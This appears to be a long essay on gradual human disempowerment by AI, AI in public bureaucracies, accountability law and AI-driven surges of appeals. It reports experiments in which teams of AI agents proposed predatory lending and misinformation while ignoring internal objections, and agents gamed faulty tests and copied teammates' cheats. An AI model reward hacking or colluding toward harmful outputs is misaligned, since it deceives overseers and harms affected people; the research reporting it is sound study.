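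Davidson agrees that states would have less reason to care about ordinary citizens, but he does not see why the people at the top would lose control as well. If alignment works, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies can each ask a truthful AI adviser where events are heading, and they are few enough to strike a deal. He therefore thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are cases of one of two more familiar dangers, misaligned AI or extreme power in the hands of a few people. He guesses that a future where all humans lose power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either.

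Kulveit replied that owning shares and paying out tax revenue both depend on a state that enforces the rules, so people would have to rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson answered that they already rely on it completely. A colleague replying on Kulveit's behalf made the better argument that people who can work can recover from a theft. A carpenter whose savings are stolen can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on a pension may starve if it is taken.

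The same colleague pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This is no longer true of Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, but much of the rise in its value had already gone to private investors. The shares also bring very little control because of the founders' special share. Davidson is probably right that human owners would receive the income from AI at first, but most of them would have almost no say over the AI itself.

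The two sides also disagree about whom a government's AI systems would obey. Kulveit thinks that if the systems served the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee the first danger and change the systems' goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not carry out the state's formal duty to protect its people. Kulveit's reply relies on the view that large institutions have aims of their own, which officials serve more than they direct. The evidence about Anthropic's founders and trustees suggests that this is true of only some institutions.

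Another of the paper's co-authors thought that leaders might knowingly give up power. A ruler could agree to let an AI take over his domain after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then, and his rivals would feel pressure to make the same bargain or fall behind. Even leaders who wanted to stop could fail to agree on how to divide the gains from stopping.

Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies, customers who prefer AIs that flatter them, and a public that dismisses warnings as attacks from political opponents. Nobody in this world sells a truthful adviser on the subject, because truthful advisers make everyone look bad. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

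For someone outside the elite, it may make little difference whether ten people or a million AI systems run the world. Davidson's objection therefore weakens the claim that all humans would lose power, but most of the danger to the public remains. The objection matters a lot for prevention, because stopping a small group from seizing power requires different laws from stopping a gradual loss of power by humans in general.

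As a remedy, he also suggests that the government could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and by law let them spend only the returns. At a 4% return, £500,000 would provide £20,000 a year. This could be safer than a basic income paid out of each year's budget. In Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview, Duvenaud worries that people living on a basic income would resemble baby birds in a nest, each gaining only what another loses. They would have less to fight over each year if they owned capital. A government could still confiscate it, but taking capital from the whole population would be more conspicuous than failing to raise a payment.

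### A king's signature and a citizen's vote

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, offers an answer to the third premise that does not depend on who owns what. It expects humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia* agrees that people would keep these powers but predicts that the powers would stop mattering.

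Kulveit compares voters to the British monarch. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, and its predecessors date from about the thirteenth century, when the king decided what to collect and how to spend it. Today he decides neither. One reader of Davidson's post objected that the monarchy did not lose its power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after another struggle. Later kings gave up power peacefully because they knew what had happened to these two. On this reading, the comparison supports the usual fear of a violent takeover better than the fear of a gradual one.

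Another reader gave an explanation closer to Kulveit's. Medieval kings were useful to the lords because a royal court could settle their disputes without a war. Once kings tried to rule in earnest, that justification disappeared. Both explanations can be true, since a king who is no longer useful is easier to overthrow.

Voters are better protected than kings in one respect, because there are millions of them and many of their relatives work for the state. An election result takes effect because officials hand over their offices and soldiers refuse to help a president who has lost. Duvenaud observes that the hard part of a coup today is persuading enough soldiers and commanders to go along with it. With an automated army, a plotter would only need to control the software, so a country could lose its elections within a week even if they had worked for decades.

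Duvenaud thinks the most likely outcome is that people's hold on the state weakens for a while, and then someone or something seizes power quickly. His view is fairly close to that of Davidson, who fears the seizure most. They differ mainly about whether the earlier weakening deserves attention in its own right.

### Resistance

Davidson also asks why people would not fix these problems as they appeared. A coup may leave no time to respond, but a gradual decline gives people years to notice it, and AI systems could help them find a solution. The fourth premise is supposed to explain why their attempts to fix the problems would fail.

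A loss of influence in one part of society can cause losses elsewhere without the decline continuing indefinitely. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and each loss causes another elsewhere that is four-tenths as large. The losses are 10, 4, 1.6 and so on, which add up to about 17. The decline continues without limit only if each loss causes another at least as large. If people instead respond to the first loss by winning back four-tenths of it, they end up losing only 6. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the premise that the decline would continue without limit is a conjecture that the reactions that add to losses will be stronger than those that reverse them.

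In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and colleagues left out the second kind of reaction, because in their account feedback always makes matters worse and the public hardly fights back. Past technologies provoked a lot of resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He expects similar conflict over AI, perhaps between "AI-loyalists" whose income depends on the industry and radicals who have lost their jobs to it. Many of the people at risk this time are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

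He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI or control what people hear about it. He therefore thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely. He uses "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how companies develop it or governments regulate it. Predicting disempowerment could then help to prevent it.

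The historical cases are less encouraging than they sound. The Luddites lost after the government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. Hollywood's writers did much better in 2023, when a strike won them limits on studios' use of AI, but the strike worked because the studios still needed writers. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would cost the studios nothing. Canadian truckers blocked Ottawa with their trucks in 2022 to protest against a vaccine rule, and Duvenaud similarly argues that people won't be able to do this once trucks drive themselves.

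People's power as voters does not depend on their work in the same way, and the American elections of November 2026 were an early test of that power. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups favouring AI safety did well. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

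The election supports Jedlička on one important point, because the public resisted and the side with an industry's money behind it did not get its way. It is weaker evidence about the fourth premise, which concerns what happens after people have lost their jobs, no longer pay taxes and cannot strike. Most of these voters still had jobs, paid taxes and could strike. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen whoever was in charge. The election does suggest that resistance starts early, while people still have the power to make it effective.

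### A continuation or a break

Manheim and Duvenaud partly disagree about whether AI would accelerate a loss of control that is already under way. Manheim thinks power has been moving towards bureaucracies and corporations for a long time, and that AI would carry this further. Duvenaud also describes AI as strengthening existing forces that lead to results nobody wants, such as clickbait, which viewers regret watching and producers know is worthless. But he thinks those forces did limited damage as long as institutions needed people, and that removing this need would be new.

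The two ideas lead to different predictions. If AI continues an old trend, the harm should appear where procedures already cause it, such as in benefit offices and call centres, and should grow as institutions automate more decisions. People might go on getting richer and living longer while having less say, just as British employees have had less say over their tasks since the 1990s. An office that kept a good appeals process and staff with discretion should largely avoid the problem, whatever happened to wages elsewhere.

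If AI breaks with the past, the warning sign is a fall in labour's share of income and in the share of taxes that workers pay. Until then, life might improve for nearly everyone, and Duvenaud expects much cheaper goods and better services in the first years. Afterwards, governments would spend less on schools and tolerate less protest, starting in countries where democracy was already weak and the state collected the profits from AI. People without savings would suffer first. A good appeals process would give little protection, because nobody in power would have much reason to keep funding it.

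The first prediction is that AI would accelerate an existing trend, but the second would be a reversal. Over the past two centuries, most people have gained options and many have gained votes, even as large institutions spread. If people made those gains because institutions needed them, AI would reverse the gains.

The evidence so far cannot show which of the two views is correct, because workers still earn more than half of national income in most rich countries and every army still consists mainly of people. The continuation view can be tested one office at a time, with mistakes corrected along the way, which is roughly what Davidson recommends. The other view allows less time, because the clearest evidence for it would be a government that had stopped needing its citizens and started to treat them worse. By then, the citizens would have lost much of the bargaining power they needed to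 object.

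## When AI does the work of officials and staff

To test the continuation view one office at a time, it makes sense to start with offices where AI already does the work. Older software took decisions away from staff by applying fixed rules. It could average a year's earnings, but it could not read a claimant's letter saying she had lost her job in January. An AI agent can read the letter, compare it with her payslips and email her old employer, and a good agent might have got North's family to Cape Town.

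But officials do more than decide cases. They can warn that a plan is illegal, as some did before Robodebt. They can also refuse an order, go to the press or resign, and they can be fired or jailed for what they do at work. An institution that replaces them with AI may make better routine decisions but have nobody to object when it does something seriously wrong.

### Officials who have something to lose

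Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that the purposes of a public bureaucracy are to carry out the laws that elected representatives pass and to keep the state stable and capable in the long run, whoever is in government. They call the second purpose stewardship. They think both require officials to be moral agents, meaning people whom others can hold responsible for their actions.

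To carry out the law, a government has to control officials who have their own opinions and interests. It uses promotions, secure jobs, dismissal and, in the worst cases, prison. These incentives work because people care about their income, rank and freedom, and nobody can remove that concern. Engineers can make an AI system respond to incentives too, but its operator can remove the response, erase the system's memory of a penalty or replace the system overnight. Shutting down a faulty system prevents further mistakes, but in Schmitz and Bryson's view it doesn't hold the system responsible.

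Stewardship depends on differences among officials. Some are strict, some are lenient, and a few will report a minister who breaks the law. Schmitz and Bryson adopt the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's idea that these differences let officials correct each other, which also makes it harder for an extreme government to use the whole bureaucracy for its own purposes. If one AI model handled every case, such a government would only have to change the model's instructions.

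Schmitz and Bryson still want governments to use AI. They compare it to the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of a bureaucracy, which add to what officials can do without deciding where the body goes. They propose three rules:

1. For every decision that AI affects, there is a clear and fair line of responsibility to a human being.
2. People can verify that the system's output is correct.
3. An office introduces AI only where it damages neither lawful administration nor stewardship.

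An office that breaks the first rule creates what they call an ethics sink, in which people treat a machine as responsible although it cannot bear responsibility. The idea is similar to Davies's accountability sink. Naming a human to take the blame is not enough, because that person may have no real power to steer the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone blamed in this position a "moral crumple zone".

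The second rule is the hardest to follow. Schmitz and Bryson point out that checking a system's results does not require understanding how it works inside. If an AI lists the points where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether the list is right. But if an AI predicts that a claimant will be fit for work in six months, nobody can check the prediction when it is made. Checking also takes time, and an office that bought the system to save time will be tempted to check less.

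Their argument about penalties also makes human accountability look more reliable than it is. The two officials whom the anti-corruption commission found corrupt over Robodebt will probably never face a criminal trial. Most officials do not need the threat of prison to behave decently, so a well-trained AI might not need it either. But a decent official stays decent even when her employer would prefer otherwise, whereas the employer may be able to retrain the AI.

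### Resistance inside the state

The law professor Michael Livermore argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials slow down tyrannical or merely hasty uses of power by arguing with each other, talking back to their superiors and stalling on decisions they oppose. An algorithm, in his words, "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". He calls government "algocracy" when algorithms support human institutions, and "algoarchy" when algorithms have removed the opportunities for people to resist.

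Friction also helps the system adapt. Prosecutors respond when the public comes to favour more leniency for a type of offence, and a caseworker can consider a claimant's circumstances that the rules don't cover. Livermore does not think that keeping a "human in the loop" preserves this adaptability. Many isolated workers clicking "approve" would formally be in control, but they would have no colleagues to argue with and no practical way to push back.

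Friction also protects bad practices. For decades, registrars in the American South used delay and invented requirements to keep black citizens from voting. Friction inside an office can also burden the people outside who have to deal with it. Livermore admits that algorithms could bring valuable consistency to criminal justice, where a defendant can get years in prison or supervised release depending on which prosecutor or judge is assigned by chance. His argument is strongest for powers that a government could use to crush opposition, such as policing, and weaker for issuing driving licences.

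Unlike earlier software, AI models refuse some requests because developers train them to. An official who asked a model to draft an illegal order might therefore get an objection instead. This could hinder the official, but the developer decides what the model will refuse, and a government with enough influence over the developer could ask for a version that refuses nothing.

### Consistency, reasons and records

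People who favour AI in government can point to the asylum decisions in Miami, which depended heavily on which judge heard the case. A single model would at least apply the same standard to everyone. Its answers might still vary with the wording of an application, but an auditor could measure that variation. For example, she could submit the same 10,000 applications under two different sets of names. If the system approved 60% of the first batch and 57% of the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. She couldn't run this test on an official, who would notice the repeated applications.

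AI can also give reasons. A caseworker with 40 files to finish may tick a box marked "insufficient evidence", whereas a language model can write a page explaining which document was missing and how to get it. This would leave the claimant with less to work out. The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision, but that can be true of an official's reasons too. An audit of many decisions is therefore better evidence of how they are made than the explanation given for a single decision.

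Schmitz and Bryson add that a well-designed system can keep complete, searchable records of who decided what. They stress that this is a design choice, since a supplier could just as easily build a system that keeps no records. Records help only if people outside the institution can obtain them, as the sub-postmasters found with Horizon. Schmitz and Bryson also warn that a government with bad intentions could use the same records to find officials who were not doing what it wanted.

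### Contracts in Albania and care in Australia

In September 2025 Albania's government announced that an AI avatar called Diella would choose the suppliers for all public contracts, in order to end corruption in procurement. Livermore puts the value of these contracts at more than a billion dollars a year. Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's website, where, according to official figures, it helped to issue 36,600 documents.

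Livermore thinks greater reliance on algorithms may be defensible here, because Albania has a recognised problem with corruption and choosing suppliers looks like a technical matter. He also sees a possible loss, because software may not be able to distinguish a corrupt contract for an official's cousin from contracts that can help bring a newly established community into political life. A more practical worry is that whoever sets the weights for price, quality and experience could tilt every tender, while a corrupt official could rig only one at a time. But journalists and losing bidders would find one published set of weights much easier to inspect than thousands of separate decisions. The announcement was a plan, so it is not evidence that AI reduces corruption.

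Algorithms assess the needs of elderly and disabled people who apply for government support in Australia, according to *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* (Weisenberger, 2026). One in four people assessed for aged care is assessed by phone and never meets the assessor. A lot of money depends on the result, because the home care programme that began in November 2025 has eight main levels of support, worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year.

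Suppose an 84-year-old man tells an assessor on the phone that he manages fine. If she visited him, she might notice that his fridge is empty and that he can't get up without holding the table. On the phone she records what he says, and the software calculates his needs from that. The result is wrong because she assessed him by phone, and a more capable AI working from the same answers would make the same mistake. If staff have no discretion to change the result, he can correct it only by challenging it.

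### One agent against an organisation of copies

An AI system that can refuse an unethical request when working alone may not do so as part of a team. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, which trains its Claude models to follow a published statement of how they should behave. They gave 12 tasks to a single AI agent and to an "AI organisation", in which several copies of the same model had different jobs, exchanged messages and worked towards a common goal.

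In ten of the tasks, the organisation was a consultancy with managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. Shen and colleagues modelled these tasks on real cases brought by ten American federal agencies. One imaginary client was a bank that wanted to increase its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. According to its data, its most profitable customers were often poor or from minorities, because they refinanced their loans and paid late fees. An agent working alone refused to target these people and proposed loans to help customers build a credit history. The organisation proposed targeting areas where households earned less than $45,000, encouraging borrowers to refinance every 18 months, and keeping paperwork to defend these practices to regulators.

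The other two tasks went to a software team. One was to build a system that recommended news articles, where false stories attracted more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With the model Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on average than single agents at the business goal and worse at following Anthropic's guidelines. An AI grader scored each consultancy proposal against the guidelines on a scale from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect score for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also scored single agents higher, but by a smaller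 margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the AI grader gave 0.85 and 0.42.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Managers had divided the work into pieces, and an agent that was asked only for financial projections produced them without considering who would pay the fees. Agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections rarely reached the agent who wrote the final proposal. Sometimes agents added a warning to a harmful idea instead of rejecting it. In the software team, one agent wrote a strategy that recommended as much misinformation as possible, then asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had itself designed a more balanced system but approved the strategy without comment.

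Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat. The shape of the organisation made little difference, but the choice of model mattered much more. The table shows how much lower organisations scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
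| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Better training of the individual model therefore nearly closed the gap in two settings but did not change it in the third. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, but that is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails properly. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results do not show how often an AI organisation would misbehave in ordinary work. Both Claude models are now old. The experiment shows that an office cannot assume a team of AI agents is safe just because each agent passed its tests.

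### Cheating that spreads

More recent models can pick up bad behaviour from one another. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They were forbidden to write code just to satisfy the tests and told to report any task they could not complete as specified.

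Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Lone agents had no such example, but 30 of 68 cheated when Vaid merely told them that code passing the tests would count as accepted, an instance of Goodhart's law.

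Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents who then saw them cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised it reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after an early warning and 82% after a late one.

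Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, Vaid usually planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But a similar problem could arise in a benefits office where AI agents use earlier files as examples. If the office once approved a claim without the required evidence, later agents may treat that shortcut as permitted. Human clerks learn from old files too, but AI agents could repeat the shortcut thousands of times in an afternoon.

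### What this implies about human organisations

Neither experiment had human participants, so they can't show how often companies or ministries behave worse than their staff would alone. Shen and colleagues note that human organisations have similar failures, and Vaid cites research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had done so. But language models learn from human writing and may imitate how people behave in offices without having the same reasons for it. An employee whom colleagues drop from an email chain can still go to a journalist or a regulator, although the need to keep her income may make her quieter than an AI agent.

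Because the organisation's members were 16 copies of the single agent, its worse conduct must have come from the way they worked together. The experiment therefore shows that a group can behave badly without having a bad member. No experiment with people could show this, because people can't be copied, and the discursive dilemma, which concerns a group's judgements, could not establish it either. The result with Opus 4.5 limits this finding, because the same arrangement did much less harm when its members were better trained.

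It also complicates Schmitz and Bryson's view that resistance comes from differences between officials. Copies of one model did object when their job let them see the whole problem, but their objections failed because nobody had to answer them. Adding reviewers did not solve this either. An institution that wants dissent from people or AI to matter probably has to let dissenters stop a decision until somebody responds.

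### Rights to a human or an explanation

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has consented to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

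Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation may try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to give someone a loan.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act instead gives people a right to an explanation of the part AI played in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the right applies even when a human is involved in the decision, and that the organisation using the system must give the explanation, not the company that built it. The right covers only the explanation, so a woman who learns why software ranked her last for a job has no right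 under this article to have a person look at her application again.

It is also unclear how useful the right to an explanation is yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and delayed parts of it. The right appears to be in force, because the amendment does not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that whatever the amendment did not postpone applies from 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date for the right. But the right covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits. An organisation could argue that the right does not cover its systems until then.

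The Act's requirement that people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems starts on that later date too. Under the amending regulation, if a high-risk system for public authorities is already on the market when the rules take effect, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly before then.

Australia has been slow to respond to Robodebt. In 2023 the royal commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to a review, that departments explain in plain language how they use automation, and that independent experts be able to examine the algorithms. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate, but this requirement does not give people a route to a review.

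A broader bill is before parliament. The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced it on 7 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require federal agencies to assess the risks of automation, explain automated decisions and keep a human accountable, and would generally forbid them from automating judgements that require discretion. Bills from independent members seldom become law, but iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government plans its own rules, with the Attorney-General in charge.

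### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

All these rules depend on reviewers noticing when a machine is wrong, which they often fail to do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

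Officials can defer to a program even when they are able to overrule it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The program may often have been right, but probably not 99% of the time, since it relied on a short questionnaire.

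Other studies are more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran experiments in the Netherlands and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were more likely to override the wrong scores than the right ones. They could compare each score with the family's records and what the caller had told them. The Polish clerks had little time for each person, which gave them a powerful reason to defer.

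Reviewers can also make good decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better.

Arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose software gets 2 in 100 decisions wrong, and a reviewer who checks them all catches half of the mistakes but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions. She fixes one mistake and makes about two new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from two to about three. If she instead reviews only disputed decisions, and 20 in 100 of those are wrong, she fixes ten mistakes and makes one or two, which leaves about 12 wrong instead of 20.

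A reviewer of the same ability is therefore much more useful on appeals than as a routine check on every case. But appeals help only those who make them, and many people who have been wronged give up or never learn that they can object. Reviewers also need time, and language models have already greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies in Australia (Boughey 2026, *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

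## AI in the hands of individuals

Many of the people behind the extra appeals in Australia would once have given up. A company or a rich person who receives a wrong tax bill hands it to an accountant. Someone on benefits who receives a wrong debt notice has usually had to deal with it alone or find a charity with time to help. AI could reverse the loss of individual control, the argument goes, by giving everyone a competent assistant at little or no cost.

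Robodebt continued despite numerous defeats at the tribunal, which AI assistants might have changed. If they had drafted appeals for even a tenth of the more than 400,000 people affected, the tribunal would have received more than 40,000 appeals about the same mistake, and the department could hardly have kept treating them as unrelated disputes.

People already ask AI about government. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) classified about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Among Americans' conversations outside work, the share about government services and civic duties was almost twenty times the share of their time that Americans spend on them. Around half of these conversations about government took place outside office hours, and the most common subjects were licences, taxes, fines and fees. Such requests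 still make up only about 1% of those to Google's Gemini. The data also cannot show whether the advice was right or whether people got the licences they asked about.

Not everyone has this help yet, though far more people can afford a chatbot than a lawyer. Iscenko and colleagues found that a country's AI use per person rises almost in proportion to its income, and that the fifth of countries with the lowest use account for only 2% of conversations.

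### How agents lower the three costs

Dealing with an office's procedures imposes learning, compliance and psychological burdens. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, match each burden to things that AI agents can do, or may soon do reliably.

An AI agent could make it easier for the 70-year-old widow to get help with her food bills. It could lower her learning costs by explaining the rules in plain language and comparing them with her income and savings. A more capable agent could check regularly for programmes she had never heard of and tell her when she qualified. Her compliance costs would fall if the agent filled in the form, found the bank statements, got through the website and kept track of deadlines. It could also reduce the psychological costs by keeping a record of her case, so that she doesn't have to explain it to each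 new official, and by following up with the office when nothing happens. She may still be ashamed to claim, but she can ask about it without anyone knowing.

In the Pennsylvania experiment, letters and assistance from a person tripled enrolment, which suggests that this kind of help can matter a great deal. But the letters went to people who had not asked for them, and a chatbot that waits for questions does not help someone who never thinks to ask. An agent that looks for programmes unprompted may therefore be more valuable.

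AI agents can also get people more money from a claim, as a good accountant gets a client a larger refund. Companies that take a share of the proceeds already submit flight-delay and injury claims in bulk, and AI makes this cheaper. The customer's gain then depends on the share the company keeps.

An agent is of little use if it cannot read the government's website. *RADAR* (2026) therefore proposes measuring whether AI systems can find and understand official information. This reverses Scott's idea of legibility, because the government's rules now have to be readable to the citizen's software.

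People can also understand a procedure without having influence through it. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested VoicesView, an AI tool that helps residents follow what members of the public say at council meetings. Among 72 participants, the share who knew their city's rule on public comments rose from 53% to 74% after they used the tool, while the share who thought that commenters could influence the council rose only from 49% to 51%. The researchers had expected this because the tool contained nothing about how councillors voted or whether a comment had changed anything.

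### A surge of requests

A service that relied on people giving up may struggle when they no longer do. Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service and substantially strain it. Number and complexity can rise separately. An agent that finds new entitlements produces more applications, while one that drafts letters may make them much longer without increasing their number.

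Researchers used language models to search for government services affected by AI in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits to freedom of information. The search produced 2,288 candidates. A service counted as a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. A person checked each case before it went into the final list, which contained 84 services in 11 jurisdictions. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of these cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

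In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text with little effort and did the rest themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet that agents navigating government websites on their own are causing surges. This may be partly because officials can recognise an AI-written letter more easily than a short form filled in by AI.

The paper makes no causal claim. Only 25 of the cases have figures for demand over time, and in some of those demand began rising before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The paper argues that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have independently made the same mistake. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and blaming AI is less embarrassing than admitting that an office makes bad decisions. On the other hand, including only cases where someone publicly blamed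 AI must have excluded many real ones.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, are the best-documented example. Claimants generally pay no court fees and do not need a lawyer, so the main obstacle to suing has been writing the case. Some of these courts reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025 and blamed it largely on AI. According to Schmitz and colleagues, some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

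The rise looks smaller across a whole state. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports 66,308 new suits in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, in 2025. This was 9% more than in 2024 but fewer than in any year from 2014 to 2021. VdK (2026), a large German welfare association, reports that the number of new cases nationwide fell by about 182,000 between 2010 and 2024, and blames inefficient courts and declining trust in them. Part of the rise may therefore come from people with a grievance who would have sued in 2010 but until recently would not have bothered.

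*Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports national figures on disputes with jobcentres, the offices that pay benefits to people out of work. From January to July 2026, formal objections rose by 31% and suits by 19% compared with the same months of 2025. Urgent applications, in which a claimant asks the court to order a payment before it decides the main case, rose by 125%. But the advice groups that published these figures say jobcentres have become much harsher, which would produce more disputes even if nobody used AI. Harsher decisions and AI could both have contributed, since a harsh decision gives someone a reason to object and AI makes it easier to do so.

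Judges worry about the quality of the new cases. In an interview with Rath (2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*), the president of Germany's Federal Social Court complained of AI-written submissions that lead nowhere and warned that they could block the justice system. NRV (2026), an association of German judges, notes that courts must examine these submissions carefully even when they contain made-up content, so everyone may have to wait longer.

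The evidence on the quality of cases is mixed. About a third of the suits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, and mistakes or omissions by the office decided half of the successful objections. In the eastern state of Saxony, claimants won 21% of the suits that judges decided in 2025, down from 23% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state government's press service. The drop is consistent with AI adding weak cases, but the rate had already fallen from 26% in 2022.

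Suppose 33 out of 100 suits used to succeed at least in part, and there are now 119 suits. If the new suits are as good as the old ones, about 39 will succeed, so about six more people will get a wrong decision corrected. If all the new suits are hopeless, the same 33 will still succeed, but the court will have 19 more cases to read and people with good cases may wait longer for a result.

So far, court waits have not grown everywhere. The president of the social court in Duisburg (Sozialgericht Duisburg) attributes a jump in urgent applications in late 2025 largely to AI. Yet the court's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) records that its average case took 13.65 months that year, down from 14.8.

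### American plaintiffs without lawyers

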